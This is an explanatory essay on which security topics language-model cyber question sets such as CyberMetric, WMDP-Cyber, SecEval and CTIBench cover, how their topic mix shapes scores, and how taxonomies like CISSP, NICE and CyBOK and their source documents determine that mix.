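# Which security topics language model cyber question sets cover, and how unevenly

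## What a cyber question set measures and why its topic mix matters

A cyber question set is a fixed collection of questions about computer security, with an answer key. Researchers use these sets to test language models (the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on security knowledge. Most questions are multiple-choice. A set may contain a few dozen questions or tens of thousands, and the result is usually a single score, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

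Computer security includes audit and regulation, the mathematics of encryption, firewall configuration, and taking programs apart to find out how to break them. A person or a language model can be very good at one of these and bad at another, so a model's overall score on a question set depends on which parts of security the questions cover.

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example question that many models get wrong: "What is the recommended interval for changing passwords?" Suppose the four options are every 30 days, every 90 days, once a year, and only when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The last is right, because current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, advises against routine changes. People pick weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. Many older guidelines required a change every 30 days,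 and models trained on them tend to repeat that advice.

A program shows the model the question and options, reads the letter it chooses, and checks that letter against the answer key. With four options and one right answer, blind guessing scores about 25%, so 25% is effectively the bottom of the scale.

The right answer is always among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, which makes the test easier than the work it stands for. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), a paper on writing security tests for students, points out that thinking of a vulnerability is often much harder than spotting it in a list. A model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge, but a high score is weaker evidence because the model may still be unable to put the knowledge to use.

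### The sets

Eleven sets come up repeatedly in what follows.

- CyberMetric, by Tihanyi and colleagues, has 10,000 questions, with smaller versions of 2,000, 500 and 80.
- CSEBenchmark has 11,050 questions. Its makers are Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*.
- SecEval, by Guancheng Li and colleagues, has 2,126 questions by Wang and colleagues' count.
- CTIBench, by Alam and colleagues, has 2,500 multiple-choice questions by the same count, plus other tasks.
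- SecQA, by Zefang Liu, has about 200 questions.
- RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 240 open-ended ones. Its makers are Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*.
- SecBench, by Jing and colleagues, has 44,823 multiple-choice questions and 3,087 short-answer ones, according to Suryanto and colleagues.
- CS-Eval, by Yu and colleagues, has 4,369 questions of several kinds, according to the same source.
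- CyberCertBench consists of four sets of certification questions, with 200, 141, 53 and 43 questions. Its makers are Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*.
- WMDP-Cyber had 2,225 questions when Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first released it as one part of a test that also covers biology and chemistry. They later removed some overlong cyber questions, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms.
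- MMLU Computer Security is the security part of a general exam for language models by Hendrycks and colleagues. Suryanto and colleagues' scores on it are all whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 questions.

### Who uses them

Developers of security models use cyber question sets to show that their training worked. Suryanto and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on security material. They then compared the result with Qwen3-8B, the general-purpose assistant from the same family, on nine published tests. Their model averaged 81.3% and Qwen3-8B averaged 75.7%, a 5.6-point lead that is one of the paper's headline results.

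Buyers instead want to know which model suits their work. Wang and colleagues compared 12 models against six real job roles and found that the best match depended on the job. GPT-4o was the best match for a senior intelligence analyst at Google, and Deepseek-V3 for a privacy engineer at Amazon. Keppler and colleagues used a pass mark of 80%, roughly what people need to pass professional certifications. The top models reached it on questions about Cisco networking, but no model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring products from Fortinet, a firewall maker. A company that runs Fortinet equipment would therefore learn very little from the Cisco score.

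People who check new models for dangerous capabilities want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and WMDP-Cyber is the question set they use most readily. The UK government's library of ready-made tests includes it (Inspect Evals, *WMDP*). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a score of 63.6% on a subset of WMDP-Cyber for the company's new coding model, compared with 70.5% for the older Llama 4 Maverick. The report also includes results from hands-on hacking exercises.

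Hands-on exercises count for more than question sets in judging cyber risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 91% on WMDP-Cyber, up from 79% for Grok 4. But xAI based its judgement of cyber risk on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, where the model solved 53%. Four months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) listed four other tests under cyber and kept WMDP only for biology and chemistry. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, advises against basing such a judgement on any single test.

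### The score is a weighted average

A domain is one named part of security, such as cryptography or cloud security. The topic mix of a question set is the share of its questions that falls in each domain. If every question belongs to exactly one domain, the overall score follows from the topic mix and the model's accuracy in each domain:

S = Σₖ pₖ · aₖ

Here S is the overall score, pₖ is the share of questions in domain k, and aₖ is the fraction of those questions that the model answers correctly. The shares add up to 1. The formula holds exactly for any question set and any model, because it is equivalent to adding up the right answers from every domain and dividing by the total number of questions.

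Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions on governance (policies, regulation, audit) and 50% of questions on reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). On a set of 900 governance questions and 100 reverse-engineering questions, it gets 810 and 50 right, and scores 86%. On a set of 350 governance questions and 650 reverse-engineering questions, it gets 315 and 325 right, and scores 64%, even though the model hasn't changed.

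With two domains, the gap between the two scores is the change in one domain's share times the difference between the two accuracies. In the example that is 0.55 × 0.40, or 22 points. The topic mix therefore affects a model's score only if its accuracy differs between domains, and the effect grows with that difference. Weakness in a small domain also barely changes the overall score. If the model knew nothing about reverse engineering and guessed, its accuracy there would fall to 25%, but its score on the first set would drop only from 86% to 83.5%.

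Averages over several tests work the same way, with tests in place of domains. Each of Suryanto and colleagues' nine tests counts for one ninth of the average. Their model beat Qwen3-8B by 22.7 points on a test that asks the model to match known vulnerabilities to the type of programming weakness behind them, and lost by 6.1 points on another. Including the vulnerability-matching test is legitimate, but without it the average lead falls from 5.6 points to about 3.5.

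It is harder to say how much real models' accuracy differs between domains. Suryanto and colleagues found that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, scored 95.6% on the 500-question version of CyberMetric and 76.5% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, which cover intelligence about attackers and their methods. Topic may explain some of that gap, but so may a difference in how hard the questions are. Comparing accuracy by domain within a single set gives better evidence, though the questions in one domain may still be harder than those in another.

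### Coverage, balance and the target mix

People who complain about a question set's topics often run together two faults that have different remedies.

One problem is poor coverage. Coverage is how much of a taxonomy (a published list of the parts of security, such as the domains of the CISSP certification) has enough questions to measure a model's accuracy. If a model's true accuracy in a domain is 80%, its score on 1,000 questions will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of that. With 43 questions, the size of the smallest CyberCertBench set, the margin is about 12 points. With nine, it is about 26 points, which is too wide for the score to be useful.

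Tihanyi and colleagues gave the 80-question version of CyberMetric to 30 volunteers. They list nine domains for the full set, so an even split would put about nine of the 80 questions in each. The experienced participants averaged 72%, while GPT-4o scored 96%. The paper concludes that machines have overtaken people in answering closed-book questions across all of security knowledge. GPT-4o's overall lead is clear enough for that mix of questions, but 80 questions are too few to show that it leads in a particular domain, such as cloud security or cryptography.

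The other fault is poor balance. Balance is how closely the topic mix matches the target mix, which is the share each topic should have for a stated purpose. One simple measure is to add up the absolute differences between actual and target share in each domain, then halve the total. The result is the fraction of questions that someone would have to replace with questions on other topics to reach the target mix. If the target in the earlier example were 35% governance and 65% reverse engineering, 55% of the questions in the set with 900 governance questions would have to be replaced.

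A set can be unbalanced but still have enough questions in each domain, or the reverse. A set of 10,000 questions, with 9,000 on governance and 100 on each of ten other domains, would be badly unbalanced for most purposes. It would still give a usable, if rough, score in every domain, and anyone could recompute the overall score with better weights. A set of 80 questions in perfect proportion would have too few questions to measure almost anything about a single domain, and it would need more questions because reweighting couldn't fix that.

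Whether a question set is balanced also depends on the topic mix it is compared with. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier sets overemphasise some areas of knowledge and arbitrarily neglect others that matter just as much. They may well be right, but their standard is a list of 345 knowledge points that they drew from three online roadmaps for aspiring security experts, and a different list would lead to a different judgement.

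Giving each topic an equal share of the questions is also a choice about what to measure, because the shares depend on how the field is divided into topics. RedSage-Bench divides its multiple-choice questions evenly between knowledge, skills and tools, and GPT-5 scores 88.7% on it. Two of those categories have two subcategories each, which makes five parts in all. If the five parts are weighted equally, the same answers score 88.1%. The difference is small because GPT-5 does about equally well on all five parts, but it could be large for a model whose scores are more uneven.

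### Three purposes, three targets

The table below uses invented figures to show what happens to one imaginary model under three targets. The accuracies are the same in every column, and only the shares change.

| Domain | Model's accuracy | Hiring exam for a security manager | Test for a defender's assistant | Test for attack capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
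| Detecting and responding to attacks | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Cloud and identity | 70% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Exploitation and reverse engineering | 50% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall score** | | **80%** | **75%** | **57%** |

A security manager spends much of the week on policy, risk and audit, so an exam for that job should include many questions on these governance topics. The same exam would be a poor one for a penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission.

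An assistant for defenders has to help with an analyst's daily work, which is mostly alerts, logs and the settings of particular products. The right mix of topics depends on the employer. For a power station or a water plant, it would include many questions on industrial control systems. Keppler and colleagues found that most models fall short on the formal security standard for those systems. Defenders also need some knowledge of attacks, since it is hard to recognise a break-in without knowing how one works.

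Governance questions mostly interfere with measuring attack capability. Li and colleagues based WMDP-Cyber on the stages of a cyberattack: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. They wrote questions for each stage but put the most effort into the second, which they consider the hardest for attackers. They also favoured offensive over defensive knowledge. The topic mix is deliberately uneven, so the set would be poorly suited to assessing candidates for a management job.

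The wrong mix does more harm in this last case than in the other two. If a model is strong at exploitation and mediocre at regulation, a set full of compliance questions will lower its score and make it look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies consider tying each test to a specific account of how an attack might unfold, which amounts to choosing a target mix first. Yet the same report includes CyberMetric, as a test that Amazon cites, in a table of what it calls offensive cyber benchmarks. CyberMetric's domains include compliance, audit and disaster recovery.

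## The reference taxonomies: CISSP, NICE, CyBOK and two company lists

Saying that a question set has too much governance or too little cryptography requires a taxonomy to sort the questions into. Five are relevant here: the outline of a professional exam (CISSP), a US government description of security jobs (the NICE Framework), a British guide to what security students should learn (CyBOK), and two lists that AI teams at Cisco and IBM use to sort test questions.

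### CISSP

The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) is a certification for experienced security staff, and the membership body ISC2 runs its exam. It turned 30 in 2024, and more than 175,000 people hold it, according to ISC2's *Calling All CISSP Certification Holders* (2025). Candidates need five years of full-time work in at least two of the exam's eight domains, though a degree can replace one of those years. The exam lasts three hours and has 100 to 150 questions.

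ISC2 says the CISSP exam tests the "technical and managerial knowledge" needed to design, build and manage an organisation's overall security. Each domain has a weight, which is its average share of the questions.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security and Risk Management | Policy, law, risk assessment, staff awareness | 16% |
| Asset Security | Classifying, storing and destroying data | 10% |
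| Security Architecture and Engineering | Secure design, cryptography, buildings | 13% |
| Communication and Network Security | Designing and protecting networks | 13% |
| Identity and Access Management | Logins and permissions | 13% |
| Security Assessment and Testing | Audits, scans, penetration tests | 12% |
| Security Operations | Monitoring, incident response, recovery | 13% |
| Software Development Security | Secure coding and development processes | 10% |

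These weights took effect on April 15, 2024. ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023) shows that they differ from the previous weights by one percentage point, which moved from Software Development Security to Security and Risk Management. The weights are also close to an even split, which would give each of the eight domains 12.5%. Replacing only 5.5% of the questions in a set with CISSP weights would make the set even across domains.

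The weights come from a job task analysis, a study of what people in a profession do at work. ISC2 normally repeats it every three years. ISC2 (2024) describes three steps. First, volunteers who hold ISC2 certifications remove outdated tasks from the current outline and add new ones. ISC2 then emails a survey to certification holders, who rate how important each task is and how often it comes up, rate the knowledge and skills involved, and can suggest additions. Finally, a second group of volunteers reviews the results and decides the new outline, including the number of questions for each domain and task.

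ISC2's description gives no formula for turning the ratings into percentages, so the weights are probably a panel's judgement informed by a survey. The method favours tasks that many holders do often. If most holders assess risks every month and hardly any write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), risk assessment will get more questions. That is sensible for an exam that certifies people for the same kind of job.

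The weights may change soon. ISC2 asked CISSP holders for comments on the exam outline in early 2025 and planned the first workshop for that March. Each step takes six to nine months, so a review on that schedule would finish between autumn 2026 and mid-2027.

### The NICE Framework

The NICE Framework is a standard vocabulary for describing security work. NICE is the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, a NIST-led partnership of government, universities and companies (Brecht, 2026, *What is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity?*). Employers use the framework to describe the jobs they need to fill, and teachers use it to plan courses.

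The smallest units of the NICE framework are task, knowledge and skill statements. A task statement describes an activity someone carries out for an organisation. A knowledge statement describes something that person has to know, and a skill statement describes something they have to be able to do. NIST combines these statements into work roles, such as incident response, and groups the roles into categories. Work roles differ from job titles, and one employee in a small company may fill several roles. NIST also publishes competency areas, clusters of related knowledge and skill statements on a subject such as cryptography.

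The current version is 2.2.0, which NIST released on April 28, 2026. It has five categories:

- Oversight and Governance covers leadership, policy, legal advice, training and audit.
- Design and Development covers the building of secure systems and software.
- Implementation and Operation covers the running of networks, databases and other systems.
- Protection and Defense covers monitoring, incident response and the search for vulnerabilities.
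- Investigation covers cybercrime and digital evidence.

Many descriptions of the NICE Framework are out of date. *NICE Framework*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists seven categories, 52 work roles and more than 2,200 statements. NIST removed two of those categories, with all their roles, on March 5, 2025, according to its *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025). The two were Cyberspace Effects, which covered offensive operations, and Cyberspace Intelligence. Both have moved to the Defense Department, and NIST directs readers to the DoD Cyber Workforce Framework for them.

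According to Cyber Security News, NIST removed 12 roles from the framework. In the same release, NIST added a role for engineers who secure industrial equipment, bringing the total to 41 roles. It also removed 275 statements and added 111, reducing the number from 2,275 to 2,111. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) then added a role for managing security risks from suppliers and new statements to describe it.

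Because of the move, anyone who uses NICE to check whether a question set covers offensive operations as a job now has to consult the Defense Department's framework too. The current version of NICE still includes the search for vulnerabilities, since defenders need to find flaws in their own systems. Coverage figures based on the seven old categories also can't be compared directly with figures based on the current five.

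NICE is a catalogue without weights, and users pick the parts they need. McGuan, Raghavan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law*, did this for small and medium-sized businesses. They started with the original framework, whose 2,194 statements included ability statements, a category NIST has since dropped. They used industry and government reports to choose three common threats: phishing and other ways of tricking staff, malicious software, and attacks through the web. They then took keywords from official guides to defending against those threats and matched them to the framework, which left 142 statements, 88 technical and 54 non-technical.

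The statements they selected also differ widely in breadth. One, on knowledge of risk management processes, is relevant to all three threats, according to McGuan and colleagues. Another, on knowledge of malware analysis tools such as IDA Pro (a program for examining compiled code), is in their view specific to one kind of attack. Each counts as one statement, so the number of statements on a subject is a poor guide to how many questions it should get.

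### CyBOK

The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is a guide to the foundations of the field. The UK government has funded it since 2017, and the University of Bristol has led the work in recent years. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses CyBOK to describe what its certified degrees teach, according to the centre's page *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)*. The project was due to finish moving to its own non-profit company in summer 2026.

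CyBOK's main units are knowledge areas, each a substantial text on one subject. Version 1.1 (CyBOK, 2021) has 21 of them in five groups.

| Group | Knowledge areas |
|---|---|
| Human, Organisational and Regulatory Aspects | Risk Management & Governance; Law & Regulation; Human Factors; Privacy & Online Rights |
| Attacks and Defences | Malware & Attack Technologies; Adversarial Behaviours; Security Operations & Incident Management; Forensics |
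| Systems Security | Cryptography; Operating Systems & Virtualisation Security; Distributed Systems Security; Formal Methods for Security; Authentication, Authorisation & Accountability |
| Software and Platform Security | Software Security; Web & Mobile Security; Secure Software Lifecycle |
| Infrastructure Security | Applied Cryptography; Network Security; Hardware Security; Cyber-Physical Systems Security; Physical Layer & Telecommunications Security |

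The CyBOK team chose the areas by consulting people in the field and studying textbooks, conference announcements, standards and existing certifications. The team began with 19 areas and asked for public comments, which led it to adjust the topics within areas but not to add or remove any areas at that stage. This process determined which subjects belong in the guide but didn't rank them, and CyBOK has no weights.

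Counting CyBOK's areas can also give a misleading picture of what it covers. Cloud computing has no area of its own and appears as one of several subjects under Distributed Systems Security. CyBOK has since produced a Cloud Security Topic Guide, which is outside the 21 areas.

CyBOK and CISSP also differ in which topics they include in security. In *CyBOK Mapping Framework*, Rashid, Nautiyal and colleagues tried to match each heading in an official CISSP reference book to CyBOK. Two researchers first matched ten headings from each domain together to agree on a method, then matched the rest separately and compared their answers. A senior researcher reviewed the result.

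Some headings had no match in CyBOK. Screening job candidates is part of CISSP, but Rashid and colleagues classed it as outside CyBOK's scope. They also excluded the physical security of buildings, which they consider important but say has its own literature. Practical skills were also hard to match. A phrase such as "Writing SNORT Rules" (instructions for a tool that spots suspicious network traffic) has no exact equivalent, because CyBOK covers foundational knowledge. The nearest match is the general idea of detecting misuse, so a question about how to write such a rule would be grouped with a question about what misuse detection means.

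Other researchers have found CyBOK's categories too narrow on the social side. *Classifications and Diversity of Expertise*, a chapter of a survey of security expertise, notes that security culture and awareness span two CyBOK areas. The chapter tries adding five categories, including one for the political aspects of security, to see what the standard ones missed.

### The Cisco and IBM lists

In 2025, Cisco's Foundation AI team released Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model for security work. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten categories for finding out which topics common security tests cover and how much security material general training data contains.

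| Category | Some of the topics Cisco puts in it |
|---|---|
| Governance, Risk, and Compliance | Risk management, regulations, security frameworks, policies |
| Network, Infrastructure, and Endpoint Security | Firewalls, wireless networks, mobile devices, industrial systems |
| Application and Software Security | Secure development, vulnerability management, penetration testing, software suppliers |
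| Cloud and Data Security | Cloud design, identity and access management, privacy |
| Identity, Access, and Zero Trust | Authentication, permissions, privileged accounts |
| Security Operations and Monitoring | Logs, detection rules, automation |
| Threat Intelligence and Incident Response | Threat hunting, malware techniques, recovery, digital forensics |
| Cryptography and Secure Communications | Algorithms, key management, secure protocols |
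| Security Awareness and Human Risk | Phishing, insider threats, training |
| Emerging Technologies and Future Threats | AI security, quantum threats, deepfakes, nation-state threats |

IBM's researchers adapted this list for CyberPal 2.0, a family of small language models for defenders (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*). They changed the tenth category to "Other", for questions that fit nowhere else, and kept Cisco's other nine categories and their topics. They say they also built on the categories of SecEval, one of the sets they tested their models on. SecEval has separate categories for memory safety and penetration testing, but IBM's list has no heading for either.

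Both lists resemble how a large company might divide its security department, which makes sense for teams whose models are meant to help such departments. The headings are less useful for testing what a model knows about attacks. Penetration testing is grouped under application security, with secure coding and the management of software suppliers, while malware techniques are under threat intelligence and incident response. Neither list has a heading for exploitation or reverse engineering.

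A high share for application security could therefore mean that a test has many questions on breaking into software or many on safe programming. The share also can't be compared directly with CISSP's 10% for Software Development Security, because ISC2 puts penetration testing in a different domain, Security Assessment and Testing.

The categories also overlap. Identity and access management appears under both cloud security and its own heading, and encryption appears under both data security and cryptography. The overlap matters less if a question can belong to several categories, as Levi and colleagues allow, but then the shares no longer add up to 100%.

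### Four topics in five taxonomies

The differences are easier to see with particular topics. Take four that a question might cover:

- A risk treatment choice is a decision about what to do with a known risk, such as reducing it, insuring against it, or accepting it.
- A memory corruption flaw is a programming error that lets data overwrite parts of a program's memory that it shouldn't reach. An attacker can sometimes use it to take control of the program.
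- Disassembling a program means translating its compiled form back into readable machine instructions, usually to find out what it does.
- Abuse of cloud access roles happens when someone with a minor account on a cloud service uses badly set permissions to gain the powers of an administrator.

The table places each topic according to the published headings and descriptions. The Cisco and IBM lists share a column because they treat all four topics the same way.

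| Topic | CISSP | NICE Framework | CyBOK | Cisco and IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk treatment choice | Security and Risk Management | Oversight and Governance | Risk Management & Governance | Governance, Risk, and Compliance |
| Memory corruption flaw | Software Development Security | Design and Development, or Protection and Defense | Software Security, or Malware & Attack Technologies | Application and Software Security |
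| Disassembling a program | No obvious place; perhaps Security Operations | Protection and Defense, or Investigation | Malware & Attack Technologies | Threat Intelligence and Incident Response, or Application and Software Security |
| Abuse of cloud access roles | Identity and Access Management | No single category; it relates to the competency areas for access controls and cloud security | Authentication, Authorisation & Accountability, or Distributed Systems Security | Cloud and Data Security, and Identity, Access, and Zero Trust |

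All five taxonomies have a heading for governance or risk, so two people sorting a question set would probably agree on where to put the risk question. Anyone can then look up that heading's share of the set.

The memory question is harder to place because the right category depends on its focus. In CyBOK, a question about preventing the flaw belongs in Software Security, which covers programming errors and ways to avoid or detect them. A question about using the flaw to attack a program belongs in Malware & Attack Technologies, which covers the technical details of exploits. Under Cisco's headings, both would most naturally go into application security.

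An analyst might disassemble malware to find out what it steals, which fits Cisco's threat intelligence category, while a researcher might disassemble a commercial program to look for flaws, which fits application security better. They may use the same tool and need much the same knowledge, but questions about their work would count towards different categories, so neither category alone would give a score for reverse engineering.

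The cloud question involves both cloud services and permissions, so a single-label scheme has to put it under one or the other. If it goes under identity, the set will appear to have fewer cloud questions than it does, and CISSP has no cloud domain.

So if a set seems to "barely cover" cloud attacks or reverse engineering, the taxonomy may be part of the reason, because questions on those topics might be filed under headings that don't mention them. Checking this requires reading the questions or using finer categories.

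### Why a taxonomy is not a target mix

Judging whether a question set is balanced across a taxonomy's headings requires a target share for each heading. Of the five taxonomies, only CISSP provides these. With the other four, the person counting the questions has to supply the targets, and usually avoids the problem by assuming that every heading deserves the same number of questions.

An equal split of questions depends on whether it is made by category or by role. The NICE Framework has five categories, so an equal split by category would put 20% of the questions under Oversight and Governance. That category has 17 of the framework's little over 40 roles, including the supplier-risk role that NIST added in 2026, so an equal split by role would put about 40% of the questions there. A set with 30% would be above the first share but below the second.

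CyBOK has the same problem. If each of its 21 areas got an equal share of the questions, Malware & Attack Technologies would get just under 5%, and so would Physical Layer & Telecommunications Security, which covers topics such as radio signals and interference. The good reasons for giving radio interference its own chapter in a student guide have little to do with whether a test for a defender's assistant should have as many questions on it as on malware.

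ISC2 divides security in more than one way. The CISSP exam has eight domains, while ISC2's *Unified Body of Knowledge* sorts more than 4,700 articles into 11 learning domains. An even split would give each domain 12.5% under the CISSP scheme and about 9% under the other.

The Cisco and IBM papers judge topic coverage against targets they don't state, and they reach different conclusions. Weerawardhena and colleagues, at Cisco, call the topic mix of common security tests skewed, with too much application security and too little security operations. They don't say what the shares should be, so they seem to have something like an even spread in mind. Levi and colleagues, at IBM, used almost the same list of categories on a partly overlapping group of tests. They welcomed a particular focus on areas that include application security and threat intelligence because they think it matches what organisations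 care about, but they don't give shares for those priorities either. Both teams may be right for their own purposes, but the list of categories isn't enough to tell which emphasis is better.

CISSP's weights have a stronger basis because they draw on what certification holders report about their own work. They are a reasonable target for a test of the general knowledge an experienced security professional should have. Question set makers would find it hard to gather comparable evidence by themselves.

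But the job those weights are based on is broad and leans towards management. Security and Risk Management is the largest domain, at 16%, and governance takes up more of the exam than that because other domains cover it too. Audits come under Security Assessment and Testing, and disaster planning comes under Security Operations. When Rashid and colleagues matched CISSP to CyBOK, they placed the Asset Security domain's heading on baseline security controls in CyBOK's area for risk management and governance. Finding flaws in compiled programs is a different job, and few of the people who answer ISC2's survey are likely to do it.

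A question set could match the CISSP domain weights exactly and still contain almost no questions about exploitation. A set of 1,000 questions with the official weights would have 100 on Software Development Security, 120 on Security Assessment and Testing, and 130 on Security Operations. Exploitation and reverse engineering would most likely appear among these 350 questions, but the set's makers could fill all three domains with questions about development processes, audit plans, log storage and disaster recovery. They still wouldn't need to replace any questions to be balanced by the previous section's measure.

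Even if as many as one in ten of those 350 questions dealt with exploitation or reverse engineering, those 35 questions would be too few to give a reliable score on either subject or to affect the overall score much.

It would be better to build a test of attack capability around the stages of an attack, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP-Cyber. Test makers could then check a reference taxonomy for subjects they had missed, but they would need their own headings for exploitation and reverse engineering.

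## How source documents decide the topic mix

CyberMetric, SecEval, CTIBench and SecQA all collected documents first and then had a language model write questions from the text. The choice of documents, and the number of questions taken from each, fixed much of the topic mix before anyone labelled a question. SecBench instead got its questions from old exams and a public contest.

### Ten questions per chunk

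Tihanyi and colleagues built CyberMetric from hundreds of public documents totaling more than 100,000 pages. These included NIST standards, research papers, books, and RFCs (the documents that define how internet protocols work). A program extracted the text and cut it into chunks of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, then wrote ten questions for each chunk.

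Tihanyi and colleagues chose a fixed rate to keep the publications in balance, since a thousand questions from a ten-page document would repeat themselves. But a fixed rate gives long documents more questions than short ones. A body of text with T tokens yields N questions:

N = 10 × T / 8,000

Each topic's share of the questions is therefore the same as its share of the text.

Suppose a page holds 500 tokens, so an 8,000-token chunk covers 16 pages, and each chunk yields ten questions. A team collects 40 governance standards of 80 pages each and 20 exploitation papers of 16 pages each. The standards total 3,200 pages, or 200 chunks, and yield 2,000 questions. The papers total 320 pages, or 20 chunks, and yield 200 questions. Governance makes up 91% of the set, although the team collected only twice as many governance documents and never decided to give governance ten times the weight.

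The team would do better to find more papers on exploitation than to require 1,100 questions from each group. With that quota, the model would have to write 55 questions from every exploitation paper, and many would overlap.

### CyberMetric's round numbers

Tihanyi and colleagues publish CyberMetric's question totals for seven groups. Two groups have exactly 1,000 questions, four have 1,500, and one has 2,000. These round totals don't look like the result of a fixed rate alone.

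Someone probably set a target for each group and trimmed the questions to fit. If the number of chunks alone had decided the group sizes, seven of them would almost never be multiples of 500. Filtering makes that even less likely. GPT-3.5 wrote 11,000 questions, and several rounds of checks by language models and people cut them to exactly 10,000. Removing questions for bad grammar, wrong answers or missing context would be unlikely to leave such round numbers.

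The page count also suggests that GPT-3.5 was probably given only part of the collection. At ten questions per chunk, 11,000 questions need 1,100 chunks, or 8.8 million tokens. Over 100,000 pages, that is 88 tokens a page, or a few lines of text. Tihanyi and colleagues left out pictures, references, appendices and tables of contents, but that can hardly explain so few tokens per page.

The largest group, with 2,000 questions, is called "NIST guidelines / RFC documents", which is a type of document, not a topic. A question from a NIST guideline on encryption could equally belong in the cryptography group. The label suggests that the makers set a target number of questions for each collection of documents.

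Tihanyi and colleagues explain the chunks, the rate and the filters in some detail, but they don't list the documents, give the number of pages in each group, or say why penetration testing got half as many questions as the NIST and RFC group. The most likely explanation is that they chose each group's total, and document length decided the shares within it. For example, one group combines cloud security with identity management, and a few long identity standards could account for most of its 1,500 questions.

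The smaller versions of CyberMetric also have a slightly different topic mix from the full set. Tihanyi and colleagues say the full set has proportionally more questions on new guidelines and recent research, and that this is one reason most models score lower on it. Many users never run the full set. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), for example, uses the 500-question version because experts have checked it more thoroughly.

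### Textbooks, catalogues and a contest

*SecEval*, from a security lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, draws on a wider range of sources. Its questions on subjects such as cryptography and memory safety are based on course textbooks from Berkeley and MIT, and those on platform security are based on Apple, Android and Windows documentation. For web and mobile security, it uses guides from Mozilla and OWASP, a non-profit that works on application security. It also uses two public catalogues: the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of flaw in software and hardware, and MITRE ATT&CK, which lists the methods attackers use.

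GPT-4 wrote SecEval's questions section by section for the Berkeley textbook and technique by technique for ATT&CK. The number of questions from each source therefore depends partly on how finely the source is divided. A catalogue with hundreds of short entries can yield more questions than a textbook with a few dozen long sections, even if the textbook covers more material.

SecEval uses 200 of the more than 900 weakness types in CWE, the 25 most common and 175 others chosen at random. This kept CWE from dominating the question set, but seven in eight of the chosen types were not among the 25 most common.

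SecEval acknowledges that it covers topics unevenly and leaves out reverse engineering and malware analysis. None of the sources it names is mainly about either subject.

CTIBench's multiple-choice questions come mostly from the same two catalogues. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write questions from web pages, with more questions for longer pages. They then drew about 3,000 questions at random and checked them by hand, removing those with several right answers and correcting answers GPT-4o had got wrong.

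Alam and colleagues also list NIST guidance and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among their sources, and Weerawardhena and colleagues repeat this when describing the set. By Alam and colleagues' count, however, only 32 questions came from standards and frameworks, compared with 1,578 from MITRE, 750 from CWE, and 40 from public quizzes and other manual collection. These figures add up to 2,400, but the paper gives a total of 2,500. Even if the missing 100 questions were all about standards and regulations, those subjects would make up only about 5% of the set.

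Random sampling doesn't correct this kind of imbalance, because a random sample has roughly the same proportions as the pool it comes from. One regulation adds little to a pool that also contains hundreds of catalogue pages. In CTIBench, material on attacks and flaws crowded out governance.

*SecQA* (Liu, 2023) draws its questions from a single 120-page introductory textbook, *Computer Systems Security* (Tolboom, 2022). Liu set up two customised versions of GPT-4, one for basic questions and one for harder ones, and gave each a list of learning objectives. Researchers then reviewed the 242 questions the models produced, which include a few dozen set aside for development.

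SecQA's mix therefore depends more on the objectives than on page counts. Liu doesn't publish them, but Tolboom wrote the book to match the 35 objectives of CompTIA Security+, an entry-level security certification, so SecQA probably shares much of that exam's topic mix. Five of the 35 objectives cover security controls, regulations, policies, risk and privacy. One is to explain the techniques of penetration testing, and none is about reverse engineering.

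SecBench is the only one of the five sets whose questions come mainly from the public. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,551 multiple-choice questions from real exams, books and similar material, then ran a question-writing contest that supplied another 34,272. Contestants therefore chose the topics of more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

Experts sorted the entries into three quality levels, and better questions earned more credit. The middle level required an unambiguous answer and a source that others could check. The top level also required breadth, depth and difficulty. Jing and colleagues mention no topic quotas.

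These rules may have led contestants to use regulations and exam books, which are convenient places to find an unambiguous answer with a source. But the contest rejected duplicates, which may have pushed people towards less crowded topics. The contest took place in a Chinese setting, and 80% of SecBench's multiple-choice questions are in Chinese, so SecBench's law questions probably lean towards Chinese law. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their model on only 595 English questions, which may have a different topic mix from the full set.

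### Why standards and definitions are plentiful

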